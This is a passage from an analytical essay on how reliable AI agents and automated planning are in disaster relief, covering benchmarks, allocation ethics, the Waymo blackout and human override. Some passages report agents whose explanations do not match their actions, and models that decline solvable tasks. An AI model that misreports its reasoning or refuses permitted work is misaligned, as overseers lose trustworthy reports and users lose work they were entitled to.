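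If a check after every step finds and repairs four out of five errors, the failure rate per step falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, and the ten-step plan succeeds about 90 percent of the time. But the check has to work on the kind of error that occurs. A program can easily detect that a tool has crashed, but a flood map of the wrong district is harder to detect because it looks normal.

The formula overestimates how well models complete the longer plans in *DisasterBench*. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was nearly perfect on one-step tasks, so it should have completed nearly all the four-step plans if the steps were independent. It completed only 53 to 61 percent of them, depending on the prompt, which corresponds to about 85 to 88 percent per step. Longer tasks evidently add a difficulty, and connecting the steps is a likely source. Accuracy for all the models combined fell sharply beyond two steps.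 Only three tasks had five or more steps, so the benchmark gives almost no evidence about plans as long as those a relief operation needs.

A larger set of long tasks comes from DORA, a benchmark of 515 questions about 45 real disasters. Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Before Autonomy*, published in October, compared an expert's sequence of steps with the best of five agents on questions of different lengths:

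| Tool calls needed | Questions | Expert sequence's lead over the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 109 | 7 points |
| 4–5 | 150 | 22 points |
| 6–7 | 92 | 19 points |
| 8–10 | 94 | 34 points |
| 11 or more | 70 | 56 points |

The gap grows overall, though not steadily. The expert's sequence used the same image-analysis tools as the agents and produced the right answer for only 80.5 percent of all questions, so some errors came from the tools.

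DORA also provides evidence on why long tasks are hard. Telling three agents which tools to use and in what order increased how often they followed the correct order by 26 to 29 percentage points, but improved their final answers by only 1 to 4 points. The most common fault was feeding a tool the wrong intermediate result, such as a map of the buildings when it needed a map of the flood. An officer who reads an agent's list of steps and finds it reasonable therefore has little assurance that the final answer is correct.

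### What benchmarks leave out

Angelidis and colleagues re-analysed published results from twelve benchmarks of agents that work with satellite images and maps, including DORA, but ran no new tests. The twelve are only a selection of the benchmarks in the field. They are also not fully independent, because three of them describe new agents tested on shared sets of tasks.

Only one of the twelve repeats its runs. It ran each model three times, and scores varied by about 2.4 points on average, enough to put the order of some neighbouring models in doubt. A stricter measure is how often an agent gets the same question right in every one of several runs. If an agent gets a question right in four runs out of five, the chance that three runs picked at random from those five are all right is only 40 percent.

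Three benchmarks include questions that cannot be answered from the data provided. Such gaps are routine in a disaster, when cloud hides the ground or no satellite has passed over since the storm. On GeoBenchX, one of the three, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score on solvable tasks, 55 percent, but declined only 17 percent of the impossible ones. An older OpenAI model, o4-mini, declined 90 percent of the impossible tasks but also roughly 23 percent of the solvable ones. Neither behaviour suits an emergency, and choosing the model with the highest accuracy would not reveal the problem.

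None of the twelve measured calibration, which is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated agent is right about 80 percent of the time when it states 80 percent confidence. Calibration may matter more than accuracy for replanning, because a decision such as turning two trucks back depends on how likely a report is to be true, and an agent that assigns 90 percent confidence to every report will turn the trucks back every time.

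Completing a task is also weak evidence that an agent did it correctly. In one benchmark's case study of the earthquake in Turkey, agents running on GPT-4o finished all 120 questions, but their share of correct tool calls ranged from 58 to 96 percent. A screen that reported only finished tasks would have made the agents look equally good.

Retrying does not solve this. On UnivEARTH, a set of yes-or-no questions about satellite data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 first answered 40 percent of the questions correctly and 15.7 percent incorrectly, and produced no valid answer for the rest. After two rounds of self-correction, it answered 64.5 percent correctly and 26 percent incorrectly. It answered far more questions, but the share of its answers that were correct stayed at about 71 percent. Angelidis and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports using such agents only as assistants.

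### Do newer models do better?

Many of these scores belong to models that companies have since replaced, and progress has been fast. In the Beer Game study, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70 percent with no other change. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five models as inventory managers. Most ordered too close to average demand or chased the latest sales, mistakes that studies have also found in people.

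The more recent *E-Commerce Bench*, released in August 2026, has each model run a simulated online business five times. The spread is again the standard deviation divided by the average.

| Model | Average final assets (¥) | Spread | Runs ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 258,000 | 103% | 2 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 498,000 | 46% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 805,000 | 23% | 0 of 5 |
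| GPT-5.5 | 702,000 | 88% | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,431,000 | 22% | 0 of 5 |

This is the best reason for optimism about reliability, because the newer models earned more and varied less. Part of the improvement between the two GPT models may come from their settings, since the results list Sol, but not GPT-5.5, at a "max" setting. Results also still vary. The 22 percent spread is close to that of the untrained Qwen model in the Beer Game, although the games differ too much for a direct comparison.

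Agents can also recognise a disruption and still respond to it badly. *STOCKTAKE* (July 2026) simulates congested ports, jumps in freight prices and faulty batches. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified a port blockage in week 16. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, but it ordered nothing because it had 104 units "in transit", counting goods stuck behind the same blockage as if they would soon arrive. In other runs it spent too much on emergency air freight, nearly always in response to a real disruption.

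GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. In 87 percent of the scenarios where freight prices jumped, it never locked in a rate, even though it mentioned the problem in its explanations. A logistics officer reading those explanations would see an accurate account of events and might trust the order that followed, so the officer would have to check the quantities separately.

Agents also still struggle with longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026) tests them on ordinary computer programs, which they would have to use to fill in customs forms or book haulage. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20 to 24 percent of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model shown completed more than 10 percent of tasks that take about two and a half hours. These tasks are not relief work, and the scores may understate what an aid agency could buy by the autumn because they predate GPT-5.6 Sol.

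Newer tests don't always measure the instability that the Beer Game revealed. *EnterpriseBench* (September 2026) also uses the Beer Game, but a model plays one role while fixed formulas run the other three. This isolates the skill of a single agent but can't show how four inconsistent agents react to one another. None of these tests require an agent to decide which people should get help first.

A small number of runs can also miss rare disasters. GPT-5.6 Sol did not go bankrupt in five runs, but a model that failed 45 percent of the time would still get through five runs without failing about once in 20 tries. By the same standard, a model that completed 30 runs without failing, the number of runs in the Beer Game study, could still have a true failure rate of nearly 10 percent. To show that fewer than one run in a hundred ends in disaster, an agency would need about 300 runs without one,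 in a simulation that resembles its own operation.

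## How does an automated plan decide who gets help first?

Someone has to decide what a plan's score measures. That decision determines who waits for help, so it is a moral choice even if an engineer makes it when configuring the software. A planning agent could complete 300 simulated operations without a catastrophic failure and still send food to the wrong people.

### Two towns and 100 truck-days

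Suppose an agency has 100 truck-days this month, where a truck-day is one truck working for one day. Town A needs 80 tons of food, and each ton takes one truck-day to deliver. Town B is remote and needs 40 tons, and each ton takes two. Meeting both needs would take 160 truck-days, so some people won't get all the food they need.

If the optimiser maximises the tons delivered, it fills A's order first, because a truck-day moves twice as much food there. A gets all 80 tons. The remaining 20 truck-days carry 10 tons to B, a quarter of what it needs. The agency could instead require the same coverage in both towns, meaning the same share *f* of each town's need:

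(80*f* × 1) + (40*f* × 2) = 100

This gives *f* = 0.625, so A gets 50 tons and B gets 25. The total falls from 90 tons to 75.

Then rain damages the road to B, and each ton delivered there takes four truck-days. A clerk enters the new figure and the optimiser runs again. If it maximises tons, B's delivery drops to 5 tons and A's does not change. If it equalises coverage, coverage in both towns falls to about 42 percent, or 50 tons in all, and people in A lose a third of their food because of a road they never use. Nobody at the agency chose either outcome, since the clerk only reported the state of the road.

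Totals can hide such a change. Under the rule that maximises tons, B's ration halves while the agency's total falls by less than 6 percent, from 90 tons to 85. Under equal coverage, the amount of food given up for equality rises from 15 tons to 35. Managers who accepted the smaller loss might not accept the larger one, but they can reconsider only if someone has set the program to pause for their decision.

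### Impartiality and deprivation costs

Maximising tons conflicts with impartiality (help according to need alone), since people in B get less only because they live far away. A serious argument for maximising tons is that the 15 tons given up for equality would also have fed people. That argument rests on a different principle, doing the most good in total.

Equal coverage fits impartiality better if people in the two towns are equally badly off. If children in B are already severely malnourished, impartiality seems to put B first. B then gets its full 40 tons and A gets 20. After the rain, the same rule sends 25 tons to B and nothing to A, although A needs twice as much.

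Operations researchers have proposed avoiding these extremes by accounting for deprivation cost, which is the harm people suffer from going without something they need. They often express it in money so that an optimiser can add it to the cost of transport. They generally assume that it grows faster the longer people go without, so the tenth day without food counts for more than the first. The truck example in the section on replanning counted every day of delay equally.

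Suppose families eat full rations until the food runs out, so a town that receives 75 percent of a 30-day supply has no food for 7.5 days. The optimiser minimises

Harm = *n*A × (*d*A)^p + *n*B × (*d*B)^p

where *n* is the number of people in each town, *d* is the number of days they go without food, and *p* sets how fast the harm grows. In the best plan, one more truck-day would reduce the harm by the same amount in either town. If both towns get some food but less than they need, it follows that

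*d*B / *d*A = (*c*B / *c*A)^(1/(p − 1))

where *c* is the number of truck-days per ton. With *p* = 2 and the road to B still intact, people in B go without food for twice as long as people in A, 15 days against 7.5. With *p* = 1, every day counts the same and the optimiser maximises tons again. As *p* grows, the plan approaches equal coverage. The moral choice is still there, but it is now in an exponent that few people outside the technical team will look at.

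The table compares the four objectives before and after the rain.

| Objective | A before | B before | A after | B after | Total tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most tons | 80 t (100%) | 10 t (25%) | 80 t (100%) | 5 t (12.5%) | 90, then 85 |
| Equal coverage | 50 t (62.5%) | 25 t (62.5%) | 33 t (42%) | 17 t (42%) | 75, then 50 |
| Least harm, *p* = 2 | 60 t (75%) | 20 t (50%) | 64 t (81%) | 9 t (22%) | 80, then 73 |
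| B first | 20 t (25%) | 40 t (100%) | 0 t | 25 t (62.5%) | 60, then 25 |

After the same bad news about B's road, A's ration does not change, falls by a third, rises slightly or drops to zero, depending on the plan's objective.

Deprivation costs are also hard to measure. One method is to ask people how much they would pay for water after a given number of hours without it. But poor people can pay less, so an optimiser using their answers would give their thirst less weight. An agency can avoid this by using one harm curve for everyone, but it then has to justify that curve.

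### Stanford's vaccine list

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine, a university hospital system in California, used a scoring rule to decide which staff would get its first COVID-19 vaccines. Only seven of its more than 1,300 residents (doctors in training) were selected for the first 5,000 doses, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2020). Many residents were treating COVID-19 patients. ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) found that higher-ranking doctors with a lower risk of catching the virus from patients were selected instead.

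Stanford Medicine's rule gave each employee a score between 0 and 3.48, and higher scores meant earlier vaccines. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) lists age, COVID-19 prevalence and state guidelines among the rule's inputs. Mary Leonard, who chaired the pediatrics department, explained that the rule favoured staff over 65 or under 25, people from badly affected communities and those most likely to catch the virus outside the hospital. Most medical residents are in their late twenties or thirties, so few benefited from the age criteria, and the rule gave too little weight to exposure at work.

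*3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020) traces the problem to the algorithm's objective. A hospital that wants to prevent deaths will favour older staff, and one that wants to prevent infections will favour staff who meet infected patients. Stanford's rule appears to have aimed mainly at preventing deaths. It also seems to have used the exposure a job normally involves instead of what staff actually faced that winter. A 68-year-old clinician who had switched to video appointments would therefore have ranked highly despite having little contact with infected patients.

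The California Department of Public Health's *Allocation Guidelines COVID 19 Vaccine Phase 1A* (2020) named two initial goals: keeping essential health services running and preventing severe illness in those at highest risk. The guidelines did not settle who should go first, because the first goal is a reason to vaccinate a young intensive care doctor early, while the second is a reason to start with older colleagues. Stanford's chief medical officer, Niraj Sehgal, similarly wrote that different weights would have put different groups at the back of the line.

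The hospital gave more than one explanation. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) reports that a director told protesting doctors, "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work". But people had written every instruction, and the rule involved no machine learning. Sehgal later said that the first lists were drafts for review, and that the mistake was publishing them and treating them as final. The chief residents wrote that leaders had known of the error on the Tuesday, three days before vaccinations began. Sehgal declined to say whether leaders had known of an error in the algorithm, but said they began correcting course on the Thursday.

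Leonard's account is the most useful for relief planners. She wrote that most residents were in line for the first 10,000 doses, but that leaders had not realised almost none were in line for the first 5,000. The same ranking could look acceptable with 10,000 doses and exclude nearly all residents with 5,000. A relief agency faces the same danger when it approves a priority list for a full warehouse and only half the food arrives.

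Andrew Beam, a Harvard epidemiologist, told Ross and Brodwin that the hospital could have caught the error by collecting staff members' jobs, ages and levels of training, running the rule and counting the residents it selected. Instead, Stanford corrected the list after the protest by dropping the rule and having departments decide who was eligible. The new method still considered age and health conditions but gave more weight to where people worked, with emergency, intensive care and COVID-19 units in the highest of three exposure levels. Faculty who had received early places had to wait for front-line residents and fellows. By the night of Monday 21 December, three days after the protest, more than 600 residents and fellows had received a vaccine, according to The Stanford Daily.

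Mistakes of this kind often go unnoticed for longer than one involving a hospital's residents, who are easy to count. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley, told Government Technology that Stanford had asked its algorithm the wrong question, as had the designers of a health-care program he studied. That program used patients' medical spending to estimate how sick they were, so it rated Black patients, who tend to spend less, as healthier than equally sick white patients. His team estimated that fixing this would raise the proportion of Black patients getting the care they needed from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Tons delivered are a similar stand-in for hunger relieved, and are most misleading for places that are expensive to reach.

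### Asking a language model who comes first

An agency that has not written down an objective might ask a language model to rank people directly. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tried this with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers there decide which households get scarce long-term help, guided by vulnerability scores from official questionnaires. The models' rankings did not affect any real household.

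In one experiment, eight models chose which of two households should get transitional housing, a long-term programme with more support than a night shelter. The researchers used ten pairs of households and asked about each pair ten times. When the prompt included only a prediction of how likely each household was to become homeless again, seven of the eight models consistently favoured the lower-risk household, and GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the higher-risk one. Under US federal policy, these services are meant to consider vulnerability. The prompt gave no principle for choosing, so the choices reflected each model's default, which for most of them conflicts with helping the most vulnerable first.

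The models behaved much like members of the public who had done the same task in an earlier study. Agreeing with untrained people on ten pairs is a low standard, and the second experiment was harder. In it, two small models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, compared pairs of households drawn from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. A program turned the models' answers into full rankings, and the researchers ran the whole process twice.

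Two runs of the same model often produced different rankings. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, Llama's two rankings scored between 0.13 and 0.25, and DeepSeek's between 0.03 and 0.48. The reasons seemed to change too. In one Llama run on families, moving from couch to couch was the answer most strongly linked to a household's position, and in the next it was living in a car. Agreement with the official scores was near zero, ranging from −0.20 to 0.22.

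Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, returned to the same households with three small models and added 500 emergency patients from a Boston hospital. This time they measured two kinds of consistency. One is whether a model's answers within a single run fit together. If it puts household X ahead of Y, Y ahead of Z, and Z ahead of X, no ranking can respect all three answers. The other is whether two runs produce the same order:

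τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

The models were much more consistent, both between runs and within a single run, than the 2025 results would suggest. For families, τ was 0.88 for Llama and DeepSeek and 0.93 for Qwen, so between 3.5 and 6 percent of pairs switched order between runs. Loops made up about 5 percent of all groups of three families in Qwen's answers and about 3 percent in Llama's. The paper presents Qwen as the most stable between runs and Llama as the most coherent within one. Llama's advantage is clear, but Qwen's lead in stability for young people and emergency patients is only about 0.001, based on two runs, and that is too small to guide a purchase.

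Llama-3-8B appears in both papers and performs better in the second. In 2025 the researchers asked which household to prioritise. In 2026 they asked which was more vulnerable, defined as more likely to need help again within two years even after receiving assistance. They also asked for a short reason and used another model to extract the decision. Because they made these changes together, nobody can tell how much the definition contributed to the improvement, though a vague question could plausibly make answers unstable.

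A consistent ranking can still be bad. A model that always put large families last would score perfectly on both measures, and *Can LLMs Rank?* did not test whether people agreed with the rankings. Because the records were confidential, the researchers used models of seven or eight billion parameters that they could run on their own computers, so the results give little evidence about the much larger models that companies sell. A relief agency that wants to keep its registration lists off other firms' servers may also be limited to models it can run on its own computers.

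*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) included newer and larger models but used a more artificial task. Each model played one of four pirates dividing ten items, and judged whether its share was acceptable or should be swapped. The researchers compared the models' answers with 1,500 answers from 150 people to the same questions. Agreement ranged from 55 percent for DeepSeek-R1 to 67 percent for Phi-4, a small model. GPT-5.6 Terra, the most recent, agreed 61 percent of the time. People also disagreed with one another, so no model could have reached 100 percent.

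Most models were stricter than people about fairness. When a division nearly met a formal standard of fairness, people accepted it about half the time, while the most advanced models almost never did. In relief work, a perfectly fair division of ten trucks may not exist, and waiting for one delays the food.

The wording of the question also affected which standard the models used. When Han and colleagues asked whether a share was acceptable, the models whose reasoning they could read often compared it with a fair portion or with what the others had. When asked about swapping, those models mostly considered their own gain. People's judgements changed too. They rated 73 percent of shares as fair under the first wording and 31 percent under the second, while DeepSeek-R1's figure rose from 25 to 46 percent. Renaming the pirates as refugees or the treasure as disaster supplies made little difference.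 But the game left out need, and Han and colleagues did not test whether repeated runs agreed, so the results don't show how a model would choose between two towns when one needs food more urgently.

### Are people any better?

Some of the same studies suggest that people also allocate help inconsistently. *Street-Level AI* tested how well each ranking predicted who received intensive housing help. For single adults, the main official score ranked a household that received this help above one that did not about 69 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for Llama. For families and young people, the official scores and the models were right only 51 to 57 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Caseworkers were evidently not following the scores closely.

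This does not prove they chose badly. Who got housing depended partly on whether a suitable place was free that day, and Pokharel and colleagues cite earlier work in which caseworkers sometimes passed over a more vulnerable household for one that would benefit more. But a family could not have worked out from its score why it was still waiting.

People are also open to pressure. The governor of Town A can call a logistics officer and ask for ten more trucks, and the officer may need permits from the governor next week. If the agency has published its formula, the officer can point to it, and anyone can see if the agency later changes it. At Stanford, a slide describing the rule's inputs was enough for doctors, reporters and outside experts to find the likely fault within days.

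That is a good argument for written rules, but it doesn't apply to a language model that ranks people directly, because there is no formula to read. Han and colleagues suggest asking the model to report the criterion it used, but the report may not match what the model did, just as some agents in the supply-chain tests described a disruption correctly and then ordered the wrong amount. It is safer to have the model extract facts from messages, such as how many people are in a village, and leave the ranking to a formula that people have chosen.

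People still need to check the results of a written rule. At Stanford, the residents had not seen the rule beforehand, and the leaders who had it did not notice whom it would leave out. Fixing the problem also depended on the discretion of department heads, who knew which senior doctors were working from home. The same discretion would let a department head favour a friend, which would be harder to detect in a list of names with no scores.

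## Can people override the system in time?

People override a system when they reject, change or stop what it has decided. Stanford's residents got the vaccine list overridden within days because they could see who was on it, knew who was treating patients, and could protest to people able to change it. An override requires someone to notice the error, know enough to correct it, and have the time and means to act. If any of these is missing, a promise to keep a human in the loop, like the one DLR's engineers make for the Sherp truck, means little.

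### San Francisco's blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, including many traffic signals. Waymo ran about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The taxis relied on a small shared pool of human helpers, as a fleet of automated aid convoys might.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes it first sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that their requests came in a "concentrated spike" and formed a backlog. Some cars waited at junctions for a reply and added to the congestion.

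Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours, but requests rose well above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 percent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to fetch the rest. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total overstates the trouble with dark signals.

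*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. SFMTA filed it on behalf of itself and the fire, police and emergency management departments. The timeline combines the two filings with the mayor's text messages, which Mass Transit reported in *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
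|---|---|
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, and a stalled Waymo blocks its way |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo's hotline and ask the company to move the car |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue; the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call the hotline about a Waymo that is blocking Grant Avenue |
| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire truck |
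| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service; city staff ask again when someone will move the car in front of the ambulance |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city's filing does not include what happened to the patient. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. That day, 911 received about 40 percent more calls than average.

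SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles on the afternoon and evening of the blackout, compared with six on the Saturday before. It warns that city records cannot fully separate the harm done by robotaxis from that done by the blackout.

Firefighters and dispatchers saw at once that the car had to move, but most of them had no quick way to move it. Waymo's assistants were connected to the cars but did not have enough time to act. Their powers were also limited, because they "provide advice which the system can decide to use or reject", as Waymo says in a letter that Futurism quotes. Only a separate response team in the United States could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

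Firefighters have their own procedure for moving the car, but each step takes a firefighter away from the fire. They first try to direct the car with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's outside speaker. If the company cannot move the car, it may release the controls to them.

The mayor had a faster route because he could text the chief executive, which he did five times in three hours. SFMTA says a text from the mayor had been necessary once before, in June 2025. A local charity that sees a convoy heading for the wrong village is unlikely to have a chief executive's number.

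Accounts of the cause differ. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with the company. If that was the main cause, more assistants would not have helped. Waymo blames the backlog. Both explanations may be right, but for different cars.

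### Why shared help runs out all at once

Some arithmetic shows how quickly a pool of helpers can go from comfortable to useless. Suppose 500 vehicles each ask for help once an hour, and 25 operators need two minutes per request. The share of the operators' time that this takes is

(500 × 1 × 2) / (25 × 60) = 67 percent.

Each operator can answer 30 requests an hour, so all 25 can answer 750. If the vehicles needed help independently of one another, the hourly total would rarely exceed about 570, and the operators would nearly always keep up.

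A blackout gives every vehicle the same difficulty at the same time. At four requests an hour each, 2,000 requests arrive and the operators still answer only 750. After one hour the backlog is 1,250, and a new request has to wait

1,250 / 750 hours = 100 minutes.

That calculation assumes that requests keep coming while earlier ones wait. A car that stands still until it gets an answer makes no new requests, so the backlog levels off. With 750 answers an hour, the operators can keep only about 188 cars driving at a time. The other 312 stand still, and each wait lasts about 25 minutes. A planning agent does not have to wait for one answer before asking its next question. If it is organising deliveries to 40 villages, it can send 40 questions at once, so a relief agency could well face the longer delay.

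The delay also continues after its cause ends. If the lights come back on after an hour and the vehicles return to one request each, 500 new requests still arrive every hour, leaving the operators time to clear only 250 old ones. At that rate, the backlog of 1,250 would take five hours to clear.

Real staffing can be thinner than the one operator for every 20 vehicles in this example. Waymo (2026) said in February that it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should require back-up remote operations for catastrophic failures. A back-up centre helps only if the same event does not affect it. The San Francisco outage also cut power at some of Waymo's own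 facilities, which led the company to start recalling cars at about 3 p.m.

The order in which operators answer requests matters almost as much as the number of operators. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates that robotaxi companies may be poor at sorting and assigning requests that exceed their capacity. Suppose 50 of the 1,250 waiting requests come from vehicles that are blocking an ambulance or a fire engine. If operators answer in order of arrival, some of those 50 wait for over an hour and a half. If they answer these first, 25 operators finish all 50 in four minutes. But the software would have to know which vehicles were in the way, and in San Francisco the dispatchers who had that information were on hold.

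Smith also noticed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. In that case, an operator can't get the second car in a line moving until someone frees the first. London's exception messages piled up in a similar way in 1992.

### Correct alerts that people did not follow

People can fail to respond to a correct warning even when they have time to act. In Copenhagen, a program monitored emergency calls and estimated, every second, the probability that the caller was describing a cardiac arrest. When the probability passed a threshold, an alert appeared on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, decided what to do.

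Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested the program on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the program flagged a possible arrest, a computer randomly selected whether the dispatcher would see the alert. After excluding false alarms and some other calls, the researchers had 654 confirmed arrests.

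| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |

The difference in recognition could have been due to chance (P = 0.15). Dispatchers who saw the alert were also no faster at recognising an arrest, although the alert appeared about 20 seconds before they did so. The trial counted only calls in which the program had raised an alert, so dispatchers in the first group missed 22 arrests despite having a correct warning on the screen.

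Dispatchers had reason to doubt the alerts. About 82 percent of those in that group were false. The program also gave no explanation for its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so a dispatcher could not easily tell a good alert from a bad one. If dispatchers had seen and followed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or 28 for each extra arrest recognised. The extra responses would have raised the number of ambulances sent out by only 2.7 percent, but on a night when few ambulances are free, they could delay help for someone else.

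The trial could have missed a modest benefit from alerts. Blomberg and colleagues planned it to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points, and a rough calculation from their figures gives a range from 2 points worse to 7 points better with alerts. Dispatchers in the second group may also have learned from alerts on earlier calls. The servers could not keep up with demand, and the program processed only 75 percent of calls. Looking back, the researchers thought they should have trained the dispatchers more.

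The opposite problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Both habits can grow out of experience. A dispatcher who has seen 100 alerts, 82 of them false, will expect the next one to be false too, and a logistics officer who has approved 200 good plans will expect another good one. If one plan in 200 is harmful and each takes ten minutes to check, finding a harmful one takes about 33 hours of checking on average. Few people stay alert through that much uneventful work. A more reliable system can therefore make its overseer worse at catching the errors that remain. Fluent explanations, like those the agents gave in *STOCKTAKE*, add to the danger.

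An agency therefore cannot fix oversight just by adding warnings. Blomberg and colleagues conclude that the program's alerts would have to be right more often. A relief planner could also act more easily on a specific warning, such as "this plan sends 40 tons to a village whose bridge closed yesterday", than on a red light, because the planner could check it with one phone call.

### When does the person know better?

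An attentive person with plenty of time may still make the plan worse. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies where planners adjusted some of the computer's demand forecasts by hand. In three of the four companies, these changes made forecasts more accurate on average.

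Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues see this as a sign of optimism among planners.

An adjustment in the right direction can still make a forecast worse if it is too large. If the forecast is wrong by *e* and the planner changes it by *a*, the remaining error is *e* − *a*. This is smaller than the original error only if the change goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of *e*. Suppose the computer forecasts that a district will need 100 tons and it turns out to need 104. Raising the forecast to 106 improves it, but raising it to 110 makes it worse. When forecasts are already good, there is little room for a helpful change. A large adjustment also probably reflects specific information,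 such as news of a big order, while a small one may be only a hunch.

A field experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts gives stronger evidence about overrides, because the company varied what its merchants were allowed to do. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports that when merchants could override a data-driven tool's recommendations, their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall. The overrides increased profitability for products in the growth stage but reduced it for mature and declining products.

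This is probably because a new product has little sales history for the tool to learn from, while a merchant may know which cars it fits and who is asking for it. For an old product, the tool has years of data, which may already show everything the merchant knows. By analogy, it is reasonable to guess that a relief officer's override is more likely to help in the first weeks after an earthquake than in the fifth year of a school-meals programme, but nobody has tested this in relief.

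These results may not apply directly to relief operations. They measure accuracy and profit, but an officer who sends extra food to a remote town may accept the forecast and disagree with the plan's objective. A fall in the plan's score would not then show that the officer was wrong. Running short also does far more harm in relief than in a shop, so some of what looks like upward bias in a shop's forecasts might be sensible caution in a relief operation.

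Some errors are so large that almost anyone could catch them. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, describes an automatic pricing system that charged $23 million for a textbook and another that priced thousands of products at a penny, which cost many small sellers up to £100,000. The wrong crop setting in Malawi was harder to catch because the model's output looked like an ordinary number, and recognizing the error took knowledge of what farmers had planted.

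### Human feedback in a simulated drone rescue

The case for human review looks much better in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025). In this study, a language model planned missions for three simulated drones. One mapped obstacles, one searched for survivors with an infrared camera, and one relayed communications. Ten operators each worked through ten randomly generated disaster scenes, giving 100 trials for each way of running the mission.

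Missions succeeded 94 percent of the time when an operator could reject the system's first plan and say what to change, compared with 62 percent when the system carried out that plan without review. Missions took 463 seconds on average with review and 387 without it. Operators who wrote the drones' code by hand succeeded in 87 percent of trials but took 1,295 seconds.

The operators had information the model lacked, which may help explain why these results seem to conflict with the car parts experiment. Without review, the most common cause of failure was flying into a zone of high wind, which ended 19 percent of missions. The model's fixed store of knowledge did not include sudden changes in the weather, but an operator who received a weather alert could tell it to avoid the northwest quadrant. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the alert rather than from human judgement. Feeding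 the alert straight to the model might have closed part of the gap without a person, but Ji and colleagues did not test this.

The operators also worked in favourable conditions, because they dealt with one plan at a time and nothing flew until they approved it. Having to approve every plan put them in the loop, although Ji and colleagues describe them as on the loop. Review added an average of 76 seconds per mission. If a check takes roughly that long, one operator could review at most 47 plans an hour. An operator in charge of 25 swarms, each replanning every ten minutes, would have 150 an hour to review. The paper's results table reports a lower workload with feedback, but its text says feedback raised the workload, so it is also unclear how tiring the reviews were.

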